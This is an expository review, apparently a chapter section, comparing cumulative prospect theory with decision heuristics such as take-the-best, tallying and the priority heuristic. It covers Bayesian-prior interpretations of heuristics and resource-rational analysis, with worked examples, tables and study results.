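Pachur and colleagues propose using CPT to describe users of different heuristics on common scales. They tried this on 80 students in Basel, who chose between medicines with possible side effects and between gambles with possible monetary losses. Each student had first stated how much they would pay to avoid each side effect, and the researchers used these amounts as the losses in the gambles. In the medical choices, γ was lower than in the monetary ones (0.32 against 0.44) and elevation was much higher (4.53 against 1.54), which resembles minimax's profile for losses. When the researchers compared minimax directly with expected value, minimax better described 36% of the students in the medical choices and 5% in the monetary ones.

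The fitted curves therefore suggested a difference that also appeared in the direct test. They do not prove that anybody used minimax, because a person who weighed everything but felt strongly about side effects could produce similar curves. Pachur and colleagues similarly conclude that a good CPT fit does not show that people multiply and add, since heuristics can also generate choices that CPT fits well.

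Inferring a heuristic from a CPT profile also requires consistent choices. When the researchers randomly reversed 15 of the 180 simulated choices, they could identify minimax from the profile in 36% of runs and maximax in fewer than 1%, almost always mistaking maximax for the most-likely heuristic. Pachur and colleagues did much better by comparing CPT directly with the five heuristics, identifying the true source every time with up to a third of the choices reversed. That test included the true source among the candidates, which a researcher studying people cannot guarantee.

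### The price of flexibility

For the heuristics programme, CPT's ability to imitate such different rules is a weakness. Minimax and maximax are opposites, and CPT can match more than 90% of the choices of either. A modeller with no data on a person can therefore use CPT to predict little about what that person will choose. The modeller has to estimate the parameters from the person's choices, and by Brighton and Gigerenzer's argument about variance, estimates from a few inconsistent choices will partly reflect chance. Minimax has no parameters to estimate, so it predicts a minimax user's first choice as well as the hundredth.

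The simulations partly support this reply. When Pachur and colleagues reversed 40% of the simulated choices, their method still correctly identified each heuristic's choices in at least 91% of runs, but it identified CPT's in only 28%. It attributed CPT's choices to guessing in 46% of runs and to the priority heuristic in 12%. The method penalizes complexity, and with so much noise CPT's better fit no longer offset the penalty for its extra parameters.

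CPT's flexibility has limits, though. It matched the most-likely heuristic poorly, and allowing a much wider range of parameter values improved the fit considerably in only a few cases. Expected value, a utility model with no curve to fit, described 91% of the Basel students' choices between monetary gambles better than minimax or guessing did. The reply therefore counts against models with many free parameters, not against utility models in general.

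## The case that heuristics are extreme forms of Bayesian learning

A modeller with few data can use a fixed rule, a flexible model, or something in between. The two extremes are Ann, who always forecasts that a person takes the safe option half the time, and Ben, who forecasts the share he has observed. Carla starts as if she had already seen 24 choices, 12 of them safe, and adds the real ones as they come in. After five real choices, her squared error averages 0.0083, against 0.01 for Ann and 0.048 for Ben. Her 24 imaginary choices act as a prior, which in Bayesian statistics is what a learner believes before seeing the data. With no imaginary choices Carla would forecast like Ben, and with infinitely many she would forecast like Ann.

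Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, prove that tallying and take-the-best each make the same inferences as a Bayesian learner with an infinitely strong prior. Ordinary regression is the same learner with no prior. They argue that the rules predict well because their built-in assumptions roughly match many real environments, and that a learner with a weaker prior would do better. Their argument contradicts Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that extra information can make judgments worse even when it takes no time or effort to obtain.

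### Ridge regression and its prior

In these models, each training case is a comparison of two objects. A cue has the value 1 if it favours the left object, −1 if it favours the right one and 0 if it favours neither. The outcome y is 1 if the left object really scores higher and −1 if the right one does. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the products and chooses the left object if the sum is positive. Ordinary regression finds the weights with the smallest squared error on the training cases. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, so it minimizes

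Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + θ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where θ sets the size of the penalty. If there is only one cue, and it was right R times and wrong W times, the solution is

w = (R − W) / (R + W + θ)

A cue that was right three times and wrong once has a weight of 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with a penalty of θ = 4. If it was right 300 times and wrong 100 times, the same penalty lowers the weight only to 0.495.

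The penalty is equivalent to a prior. Suppose the learner expects each weight to come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation η, and expects the outcomes to scatter around the model's sum with variance σ². The most probable weights after seeing the data are the ridge weights with θ = σ²/η². A small η makes the prior strong, so the learner needs a lot of evidence to believe that a weight is far from zero.

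Strengthening this prior does not produce tallying. All the weights shrink toward zero in proportion to R − W, and only the ratios between weights matter in a choice between two objects. A cue with four right predictions and one wrong keeps 1.5 times the weight of a cue with three right and one wrong, however strong the prior becomes.

### How a strong prior turns into tallying

Knowledge of each cue's direction is still missing. Most people know that a higher league position, if it makes any difference, makes a football team more likely to win. In their half-ridge model, Parpart and colleagues build this knowledge into the prior by cutting the normal distribution off at zero, so a cue known to be favourable can have only a positive or zero weight.

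To see what happens as the prior gets stronger, they divide every weight by η, which changes no choice. After the learner has seen the data, the rescaled weights follow a normal distribution, cut off at zero, that would otherwise have

mean = η(η²XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

covariance = ((η²/σ²)XᵀX + I)⁻¹

where X is the table of cue values, with a row for each comparison, and I is the identity matrix. As η approaches zero, the mean goes to zero and the covariance to I, so the data drop out of both expressions. Each rescaled weight is left with the upper half of a standard normal distribution, whose average is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The weights are therefore all equal, and a model that adds up equally weighted cues is tallying.

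As η shrinks, the data lose their influence because they move each weight by an amount proportional to η², while the average of the cut-off prior is proportional to η. With σ² set to 1 and each weight estimated separately, the two cues with records of 4–1 and 3–1 get weights of 0.089 and 0.086 when η is 0.1, so the better cue counts for 4% more. When η is 0.01, it counts for less than 0.5% more. As η grows without limit, the model becomes a regression whose weights cannot have the wrong sign.

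### Why take-the-best needs a different prior

Take-the-best has to learn the order of the cues from the data, so a prior that overwhelms all the evidence cannot produce it. This rules out the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights, even though it sets many of them to exactly zero and so seems to ignore cues as take-the-best does. The lasso penalty treats all cues alike, and when Parpart and colleagues worked out its limit for cues with known directions, they arrived at tallying again. *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2014), an earlier conference abstract, had paired take-the-best with an extension of the lasso.

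The 2018 paper relies on the fact that both heuristics judge each cue on its own, whereas regression accounts for how the cues overlap. A small data set of five comparisons in the paper's appendix shows the difference.

| Comparison | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
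| Validity | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1/3 | |

Cue 1 was right in comparisons 1, 4 and 5 and wrong in comparison 2, and it favours neither object in comparison 3, so its validity is 3/4. Regressing the outcome on this cue alone gives (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. In general, the weight in a regression with one cue is

w = (R − W)/(R + W) = 2v − 1

which gives 0.5, 0.6 and −0.33 for the three cues. Ranking cues by these weights is the same as ranking them by validity, and the negative sign means that cue 3 did better when read backwards.

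Regression on all three cues at once gives weights of 0.40, 0.37 and −0.34, which ranks cue 1 above cue 2. Cue 2 no longer ranks first because cue 1 or the reversed cue 3 was also correct in every comparison that cue 2 predicted correctly, and regression divides the weight among cues whose correct predictions overlap.

Parpart and colleagues' second model, Covariance Orthogonalizing Regularization (COR), controls how much the overlap between cues counts. It copies the outcome once for each cue and runs a regression on each copy. Each regression leaves the weight of its own cue free and puts a normal prior centred on zero on the weights of the other cues, the cross-weights, which penalizes large values. Without this penalty, every regression gives the ordinary regression weights, but with an infinite penalty the cross-weights become zero and each regression uses a single cue with the weight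 2v − 1.

Each regression produces an output for a new comparison, and a decision rule turns the outputs into a choice. The take-the-best rule follows the output furthest from zero. The tallying rule counts how many outputs are positive and how many negative. Suppose that in a new comparison cue 1 favours the left object and cues 2 and 3 favour the right one. Trained on the five comparisons above, COR gives these results:

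| Penalty on cross-weights (σ²/η²) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Take-the-best rule | Tallying rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (regression) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | left | left |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.36 | 0.31 | left | left |
| 10 | 0.43 | −0.46 | 0.31 | right | left |
| infinite (heuristics) | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.33 | right | left |

In the last row, the take-the-best rule follows cue 2, the most valid cue, as the heuristic would. The tallying rule chooses left because cue 1 and the reversed cue 3 together outweigh cue 2.

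The proof for COR is less tidy than the proof for tallying. A Bayesian learner is guaranteed to balance prior and data optimally only if its model of the data is correct. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that COR's model is not, since it treats copies of one outcome as if they were separate outcomes. Only testing can therefore show whether an intermediate prior beats the heuristics.

### The twenty data sets again

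They ran both models on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used to compare take-the-best and regression. The sets contain 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 18 cues. The researchers split each cue at its median, formed all pairs of objects, trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 random pairs and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size and for each of about 20 prior strengths. Two small sets had too few pairs for the largest sample.

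With the half-ridge model, an intermediate prior gave the most accurate predictions in all 20 data sets and at every sample size. The result for COR was the same, although according to the paper's appendix the peak was only "usually" in the middle for the version with the take-the-best rule. The best prior strength also stayed about the same as the samples grew. Carla's case shows why one would expect this. Her best number of imaginary choices is 24 whether she has seen 5 real choices or 500, because it depends on how far the person's habits are from an even split, not on how long she has watched.

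Part of the earlier finding holds. With 10 and 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying beat it in 11. With more training data, regression can do better. One data set covers 22 houses, and the task is to predict which of two houses sold for more, using ten cues such as the number of bedrooms. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training pairs and worse after 100.

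The half-ridge results seem to contradict this, because the regression end beat tallying at every sample size. But the half-ridge model knows the cue directions in advance. In the earlier contests, regression had to infer from a few pairs whether each cue counted for or against an object, and when cues overlap it often gets some signs wrong. In the five comparisons above, cue 3 gets a negative weight because of three cases. If the cue is really favourable, regression will count it in the wrong direction in every new case, a mistake the half-ridge model cannot make. Much of tallying's advantage over regression in small samples thus seems to come from avoiding wrong signs, not from treating all cues as equally important. The researchers took the cue directions from the full data set, including the test pairs, which made the task somewhat easier for the half-ridge model. Tallying had the same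 help, so this does not explain why it lost.

Another possible objection is that Parpart and colleagues sampled pairs, so a house in a test pair could also have appeared in training. Gigerenzer and Brighton had criticized Chater's comparison on similar grounds. When Parpart and colleagues sampled objects instead, accuracy fell by a few percent. It fell more for models with weak priors, which gave the heuristics a small advantage. The heuristics still beat regression in the same data sets, and the best prior strength was still intermediate.

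These results count against the strong form of the claim that less is more. An infinitely strong prior for equal weights would be best only if the true weights were exactly equal, and it was not the best in any of the 20 data sets. The results do not show that the heuristics are poor methods, since take-the-best is usually a better choice than ordinary regression with 20 training pairs.

### Heuristics as starting points

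A learner can also use the heuristic itself as the prior. Standard ridge regression pulls weights toward zero, which amounts to guessing that no cue matters. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, consider this an odd guess about, say, the effect of good materials on the quality of a house. They replace the penalty with

θ Σⱼ (wⱼ − wⱼ,prior)²

and obtain the prior weights by fitting a heuristic to the training data. For tallying, every cue has the same weight apart from its sign. In the five comparisons, the best common size is 0.375, so the regression starts from 0.375, 0.375 and −0.375 and moves away only as far as the data justify. For take-the-best, the weights double with each step up the ranking of validities, like the camera buyer's.

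They tested this on the same 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs and 1,000 random splits. Their main result is that, as the penalty grows, standard ridge regression falls to the level of guessing, whereas the models with heuristic priors fall back on a sensible heuristic and remain accurate at every penalty. A prior made by shuffling the regression weights among the cues was not robust, so a nonzero target alone is not enough. The pattern was the same when the models had to separate malignant from benign cases in 478 breast tumour samples. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that ridge regression may seldom meet such extreme penalties in practice. They also note that their method uses the training data twice, once for the prior and once for the regression, which could make the model overconfident.

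Statisticians have long pulled weights toward each other. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) traces the practice to early work on psychological testing, in which researchers shrank regression weights toward their mean. More recently, *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) applies a ridge penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights, to the weights of 90 methods for forecasting large stock market losses. Because these weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, the penalty is smallest when they are equal. With two methods, for example, the squares of 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 0.5, while those of 0.9 and 0.1 sum to 0.82. On the FTSE 100 share index, the penalty made the weights vary much less from method to method. This result concerns forecasting and adds no evidence about how people decide.

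### Who sets the strength of the prior?

Defenders of heuristics can reply that an intermediate prior helps only if the learner chooses its strength well. For Carla, 24 imaginary choices is the best number only because the person takes the safe option 60% of the time, and that rate is what she is trying to find out. If she had started with 5 imaginary choices, her squared error after 5 real ones would have averaged 0.0145, and Ann, who collects no data, would have had a smaller error. Parpart and colleagues found the best strengths by comparing accuracy on the test pairs, so their curves show that a good intermediate strength exists, but not that a learner with ten pairs could find it. They acknowledge that the best strength may differ between domains and that it is a free parameter, which tallying with known directions does not have.

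Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, tested a model that shrinks weights toward each other by penalizing their squared differences, and sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the training data. They simulated outcomes that depended on 20 features, all with positive weights, and trained the model on samples of 20 to 200 cases. It predicted better overall than ridge regression, the lasso and equal weights, and it beat equal weights even in the small samples. The simulations suited the model, however, because the features were unrelated to one another and each outcome was a number, which carries more information than which of two objects ranks higher. The model's advantage over methods that ignore the directions of the features shrank when some of the true weights were negative.

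Results on real data are less favourable to tuning. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compares simple and state-of-the-art regression methods on 60 real data sets. Simple methods such as equal weights routinely outperformed the elaborate ones, especially with small training sets. Nearly every data set had at least one simple method that predicted well, but no single method did so on all of them. Someone using heuristics with few data therefore still has to learn which one to use. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that with enough data a learner can test the candidates on part of the sample, but that this may be impossible when data are scarce. They add that it made little difference whether they used tallying or take-the-best as the prior, so a wrong choice does less harm if the learner treats the heuristic as a starting point.

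### Do people learn this way?

These simulations include no choices made by people. Parpart and colleagues make their argument at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the best solution to a problem regardless of the steps needed to reach it. They leave open what the mind does. Intermediate models may be too hard to compute, so people may rely on heuristics as approximations that take less computation. Other researchers develop this idea by deriving strategies from the time and effort that computation takes. Or people may weigh all the cues under a moderately strong prior, in which case heuristics fit their choices only because they resemble this process.

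Choices alone can fail to show whether a person ignored some cues or used them all. In the table of COR's outputs, a person whose prior corresponds to a penalty of 10 uses all three cues but answers "right", just as a user of take-the-best would. A person whose prior corresponds to a penalty of 5 also uses all three cues but answers "left". An experimenter might classify the first as a user of take-the-best and the second as someone who weighs the evidence.

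Records of what people look up are more informative, because an intermediate model needs every cue value. In the share-buying experiment, a third of participants followed take-the-best throughout, which is hard to reconcile with an intermediate model, although the price of information may have put them off buying more. An intermediate model more easily explains the participants who bought more information than the heuristic allows.

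The two accounts also differ on how experience affects decisions. If the prior stays fixed, a Bayesian learner's weights move toward the regression weights as examples accumulate, while a user of take-the-best may reorder the cues but never accounts for their overlap. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people might start with something like a heuristic and refine it as they become experts. In Garcia-Retamero and Dhami's study of burglary, however, take-the-best fit the choices of the experienced groups but not those of the students. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that expertise can also mean finding the right features or needing less effort, and someone who has learned which feature matters most may have little reason to look at the others.

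## The case that heuristics are the best use of limited computation

The comparison of heuristics with Bayesian learners scored every method only on accuracy, not speed. But a person comparing two houses also uses time and attention that they could put to something else. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to explain people's mental strategies as the ones that best balance good results against the time and attention they take. By this standard, a heuristic can be the best strategy even if weighing all the evidence would be slightly more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument for heuristics does not depend on saving time or attention.

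### Payoff minus cost

Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic for a situation as

h* = argmax [ E(u(result)) − E(cost(t, ρ, λ)) ]

where "argmax" picks the heuristic for which the expression in brackets is largest. The first term is the expected utility of the decision that the heuristic leads to. The second depends on how long the heuristic takes (t), which mental resources it occupies (ρ) and how much the person could otherwise gain with those resources per unit of time (λ). Only heuristics that a human brain can carry out are candidates. Lieder and Griffiths assume, for example, that counting and recalling facts are basic mental operations but applying Bayes' theorem is not.

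This is expected utility theory applied to ways of deciding instead of to options. Someone who uses the best strategy by this standard may still make choices that violate the theory's axioms, because the strategy takes shortcuts.

A resource-rational analysis has five steps. The modeller first describes the problem and its ideal solution, then assumes a set of mental operations and how much computation each one uses, and then works out which algorithm best trades off accuracy against computation. Fourth, the modeller compares that algorithm's predictions with data. Fifth, the modeller either revises the assumptions and starts again or stops.

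In 1961, the economist George Stigler weighed the cost of gathering information, such as the time it takes to visit several shops and compare prices, against its benefits. Lieder and Griffiths add the cost of thinking. Imagining every situation in which a product might be useful takes more effort than comparing prices, even for a shopper who already has all the information.

### When to stop looking

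Suppose a person chooses between two objects, A and B, using three cues with weights of 4, 3 and 2. Each cue favours A, B or neither with equal chance, and adds its weight to the score of the object it favours. The person earns the score of the object they choose, minus c points for each cue they look at. The first cue favours A, which puts A four points ahead.

The other two cues can change the decision only if both favour B, which then leads by 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 point. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so looking further gains 1/9 of a point on average. The person always checks the second cue, but checks the third only if the second favours B, because otherwise A's lead is safe. The expected cost is therefore c + c/3 = 4c/3. Looking further is worthwhile if c is less than 1/12, and at any higher cost the person should stop after one cue.

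This is a sequential decision problem, meaning that each action changes the situation in which the person chooses the next one. Here the situation is what the person knows so far. They can look at another cue, which costs c, or stop and take the object that is ahead. To solve such a problem, you work backwards from the situations in which only one cue is left. Solving the example from the start, before the person has seen any cue, gives a different best strategy for each range of costs:

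| Cost per look | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/12 | Look until the remaining cues cannot reverse the lead |
| 1/12 to 2/3 | Take-the-best |
| 2/3 to 1 | Take-the-best, but guess if the first two cues favour neither object |
| 1 to 4/3 | Look at the first cue only, and guess if it favours neither object |
| More than 4/3 | Guess without looking |

Take-the-best is optimal over a wide range of penalties for looking at a cue, even though the weights are compensatory. It picks the object with the lower score in 2 of 27 comparisons, when the last two cues both oppose the first, but the person looks at 1.4 cues on average instead of 2.3.

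With many cues, the full solution takes a lot of work to compute because the value of one look depends on the looks that may follow. Gabaix and Laibson proposed in 2005 that people simplify the problem with a short-sighted rule, judging each step only by the immediate improvement they expect from it. In the example, a person using this rule never looks past the first cue if looking costs anything, because no single cue can overturn a lead of four points. At a cost of 0.05 per look, they stop there, while the full solution is to look at the second cue. Gabaix and others found in 2006 that the short-sighted model correctly predicted people's suboptimal search for information in a simple task.

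The same trade-off applies when there is nothing to look up and the decision takes only thinking time. Suppose exactly one of two options pays each time, and it is the first option in 70% of cases. Always choosing the first earns the most, but people tend to choose it about 70% of the time. Vul and colleagues calculated in 2014 how many mental simulations a person should run before each choice to earn the most per unit of time. One is enough if carrying out the action takes at most three times as long as simulating it, and someone who follows a single simulation chooses the first option 70% of the time. When more money is at stake, it is worth running more simulations. The majority of three, for example, favours the first option 78% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths point out that people in experiments do move towards always choosing the better option as the payments rise.

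### Deriving heuristics for gambles

Mouselab, a computer display that hides information until the participant clicks on it, lets researchers apply this method to risky choice. In one version, an urn contains balls of several colours, and each bet pays a different amount for each colour. Participants see how likely each colour is but must click to see a payoff. Researchers can then see which payoffs they looked up, in what order, and when they stopped.

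In 2017, Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths assigned a penalty to each mental operation in this task and had a computer search for the best strategies. The search found a new one, SAT-TTB, which combines satisficing and take-the-best. The person checks only the payoffs for the most likely colour, one bet at a time, and takes the first that is good enough. If brown is the most likely colour and the person is content with 20 cents, they choose a bet that pays 22 cents for brown without looking at anything else. The search produced SAT-TTB for low-stakes decisions in which one outcome is much more likely than the others. In a follow-up experiment, people used it specifically for the kinds of problems for which it is optimal.

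*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a paper on robotics and control, attributes the approach's generality to its formulation as a sequential decision problem. A modeller who changes the gambles can solve the problem again to get a new prediction, whereas a heuristic devised for one task may not apply to the next.

In *Identifying resource-rational heuristics for risky choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2024) use machine learning to derive the best heuristic for a given situation. In an earlier version (2022), they reported that the method had rediscovered known heuristics, each as the best strategy for particular environments, and had found others that researchers had overlooked. They compared these strategies with people's behaviour across a wide range of gambles, in an experiment about ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. Participants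 adapted their strategies to the structure of the gambles and generally made good use of their limited resources, but they tended to collect too little information and did not always fully exploit the structure. A forecaster who relied on the derived strategies would therefore overestimate how much information people look up.

Lieder and Griffiths cite work in which people gathered too much evidence, rather than too little, before making perceptual judgments such as whether more dots were moving left or right. In a planning study they describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. The optimal strategy was thus a better guide to how well people did than to the steps they took.

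### One learner, two heuristics

A penalty for each look explains why people might stop early, but not why they would use tallying, which uses every cue. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, note that methods that build strategies from single operations easily discover one-reason rules but struggle to account for equal weights. Their own model produces both by penalizing the number of bits needed to store the decision algorithm instead of the time it takes.

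The model is a neural network that learns how to learn. Binz and colleagues train it on a long series of short tasks. In each task, the network sees two options with four numerical features, predicts which is better and receives the right answer, ten times in a row. The next task has new feature weights. Training minimizes

prediction error + β × description length

over all the tasks. After training, the network's connections stay fixed, and it estimates the weights in a new task just by processing the examples. With β = 0, there is no limit on length, and the network comes close to a Bayesian learner that knows what kind of tasks to expect. A larger β forces it to use a shorter algorithm.

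Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments. In the first, the features always appeared in order of importance; in the second, a higher value always counted in an option's favour; in the third, neither was true. With a limit on its description length (β = 0.01), the network put nearly all the weight on one feature in the first environment, weighted the features almost equally in the second, and combined them in many different ways in the third. Without the limit, it leaned towards the heuristics only at the start of each task before moving to more elaborate weightings. Heuristics emerged fully only when the environment suited them and the network had limited resources.

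The researchers then tested whether people follow the same pattern. Students in Marburg predicted which of two aliens would win a sports competition, in 30 tasks of ten trials each. They could freely see all the aliens' features.

| What participants knew | Participants | Best description of most participants | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of importance | 28 | One feature only (23) | 68% |
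| That higher values are better | 24 | Equal weights (24) | 74% |
| Neither | 27 | The trained network (22) | 72% |

The count in the first two rows excludes the network because its predictions largely coincide with those of the heuristics. In the third experiment, each alien had only two features. When aliens had four features, a substantial number of participants had performed at or close to chance.

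Most earlier studies with free information had found that people combine several cues. Binz and colleagues can explain the difference, since in their account people use heuristics if they know the ranking or the direction of the features and weigh the features if they know neither. Their test could have been harder for the heuristics, though. The competing model that weighed all the features was a Bayesian learner that did not use the information the experimenters had given the participants. In the second experiment, it had to learn from feedback whether each of the four features counted for or against an alien, whereas the equal-weight rule had to learn only one direction. A learner that knew the directions in advance, like the half-ridge model, would have been a stronger competitor.

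The network also trained on the same kinds of tasks that the participants later faced. Outside the laboratory, researchers do not know which tasks have shaped a person's strategies. Binz and colleagues suggest training on a collection of real decision problems. According to a later review, *Meta-learned models of cognition*, one advantage of such models is that they can learn people's expectations from realistic examples, so the modeller does not have to specify them.

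### Who does the optimizing?

Gigerenzer and Todd argued in 1999 that optimization under constraints cannot explain how people with limited resources decide. Calculating when further search stops being worthwhile can take at least as much work as solving the original problem. In the three-cue example, finding the threshold of 1/12 takes more arithmetic than adding up the weights.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to do this calculation, because evolution, development and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions. This resembles Friedman's defence of profit maximization, with evolution and learning in place of the market. Binz and colleagues give the same answer for their network, which needs a great deal of optimization during training but none after that. Their participants did not improve or change strategies over the 30 tasks, which is consistent with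 their having acquired the strategies before the experiment.

The reply relies on adaptation to find the best strategy. Lieder and Griffiths concede that adaptation requires either strong evolutionary pressure over a long time or enough relevant experience, and that it need not lead to the best strategy if many strategies perform almost equally well. Many do in the three-cue example. If each look deducts 0.05 points, the best strategy earns 1.70 points more than guessing, after deductions, and take-the-best earns 1.67 points more. Someone learning from results would need many decisions to notice the difference. A modeller who derives the best strategy predicts that the person will look at the second cue, but the person may have settled on take-the-best.

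### Costs fitted after the fact

If a person in the example stops after the first cue, a modeller can conclude that they would give up more than 1/12 of a point to avoid another look, and if they look further, that they would give up less. Both people then count as resource-rational, so the theory has not predicted what either would do. A modeller could likewise explain away the finding that people collect too little information about gambles by assuming that they would give up more to avoid each click.

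The theory becomes testable when the same cost estimate has to fit several situations. If the experimenter doubles the value of every point, looking further is worthwhile at any cost below 1/6. A person who stops at the original stakes but looks further at the doubled ones must have a cost between 1/12 and 1/6. The theory predicts that they will also look further if the experimenter triples the stakes, because the threshold rises to 1/4. Take-the-best predicts that they will stop after the first cue at all three levels.

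Lieder and Griffiths warn against choosing computational costs to fit the data. They recommend measuring limits such as processing speed or memory capacity independently. Where this is impossible, they would judge a model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not designed to capture. They acknowledge that these limits are still hard to measure, which can make resource-rational models hard to falsify in practice. At worst, they write, resource rationality could turn out to be a template for as-if explanations only slightly more realistic than the standard ones.

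Some evidence links computational limits to something other than the choices they explain. Binz and colleagues estimated β from each participant's choices, and in all three experiments the participants with a higher β, and so a simpler algorithm, answered faster. Bröder and Schiffer (2003) varied the load on people's working memory in a task where they had to recall the cues. They classified 72% of participants as users of take-the-best under high load and 56% under low load.

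Age is another possible test, since older people might choose simpler strategies if their mental resources are more limited. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* reanalyses the choices of 60 younger and 62 older adults in 105 choice problems involving gambles, using a model that picks, from a fixed set, the strategy with the highest payoff minus weighted cost. It concludes that cognitive factors do not explain the age differences in strategy.

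Some of the effort in these experiments may come from the display. Glöckner and Betsch argued in 2008 that methods such as Mouselab hinder automatic processes, and showed that people can combine several pieces of information extremely quickly when they see everything at once. A heuristic that is optimal when every payoff takes a click may therefore poorly predict the choices of someone reading a printed table. But the students who relied on one feature of the aliens did so even though they could see all four.

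In one of the 25 commentaries published with *Resource-rational analysis* in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the approach does not restrict what counts as a constraint. A modeller can invoke time for decisions, storage for memory and the number of variables for reasoning, which they say may lead to overfitting and "just-so" theorizing. They propose a single constraint for all domains, a limit on how much information the mind can transmit, measured in bits. The description length in the network's training is also in bits, but it measures the storage the algorithm needs, not how much a person can perceive or remember.

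Atmanspacher and colleagues doubt that the approach suits everyday decisions, for which people often cannot specify the probabilities. A house buyer may not know how to value an $800 difference between houses that cost about $250,000, but still knows that $900,000 is too much. Lieder and Griffiths can allow for some uncertainty by choosing the heuristic that does best on average across all the environments a person might be in, given that person's experience. They acknowledge that researchers have so far derived heuristics automatically only for laboratory tasks with a simple, fully known structure.

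## Does the priority heuristic predict risky choices better than prospect theory?

Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic in 2006 as a direct rival to cumulative prospect theory (CPT). They built it from earlier findings about what people attend to in gambles, rather than deriving it from how much effort computation takes. They fixed its thresholds in advance and tested it on problems that other researchers had published. They reported that it predicted the majority choice in 87% of 260 problems, compared with 77% for CPT. Critics then built gambles on which it failed, and the dispute turned to which gambles the heuristic covers.

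### Three reasons in a fixed order

The rule compares two gambles on one "reason" at a time. If each gamble has two outcomes and neither is a loss, the steps are:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
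3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The aspiration level is one tenth of the largest prize. Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people round this tenth to the nearest "prominent number", meaning a power of ten, its half or its double (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on). If the largest prize is 190, the aspiration level is 19 rounded to 20.

In Kahneman and Tversky's choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and 3,000 for certain, the aspiration level is 400, rounded to 500. The minimum gains differ by 3,000, which exceeds that level, so the priority heuristic predicts the sure sum without using the 80% probability. In the choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, both minimum gains are 0. The chances of winning nothing, 80% and 75%, are too close to decide the choice, so the heuristic predicts the gamble with the larger prize. Both predictions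 match the majority choices.

For losses the steps are the same, except that a smaller loss and a higher probability of the smallest loss are better. For gambles with more than two outcomes, the one-tenth threshold also applies to the maximum gains, and the probability of the maximum gain becomes a fourth reason.

A two-outcome gamble contains four numbers, but the two probabilities add up to one, so a person has only three separate reasons to consider, in six possible orders. Earlier research suggested that outcomes matter more than probabilities and that people want above all to avoid the worst outcome. To find out which reason people consider second, Brandstätter and colleagues gave 41 students in Linz four problems in which both gambles had the same minimum gain. In one of them, 88% preferred a 50% chance of 500 to a 10% chance of 2,500. On average, 81% chose the gamble with the better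 chance of winning, so the researchers put probability second.

These four problems also show how much CPT depends on its parameters. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values, it predicts the opposite of the majority choice in all four. With the values Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden estimated in 1999, which include an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.88, it predicts the majority choice in all four.

### Paradoxes without a weighting function

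In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that became a standard challenge to expected utility theory:

- A: 100 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer A, 100 million for sure, to B, a 10% chance of 500 million and an 89% chance of 100 million. Most also prefer D, a 10% chance of 500 million, to C, an 11% chance of 100 million. Together these preferences violate the independence axiom, because C and D are A and B with an 89% chance of 100 million removed from each. The priority heuristic predicts both choices. In the first, the minimum gains differ by 100 million, which exceeds the aspiration level of 50 million, so the heuristic predicts A. In the second, the minimum gains are equal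 and the chances of winning nothing are close, at 89% and 90%, so the heuristic predicts D, which has the larger prize.

CPT can also produce this pattern, but only with some parameters. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, B is worth about 1.5 times as much as A, so CPT predicts B. With the same weighting function, the exponent would have to fall below about 0.24 for CPT to predict A. This may be only weak evidence against CPT, because nobody estimated those medians from choices about hundreds of millions. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2008) raise a wider problem in *One-reason decision-making*, citing Neilson and Stowe's finding that no set of CPT parameters accounts for lottery tickets, insurance and several other common majority choices together.

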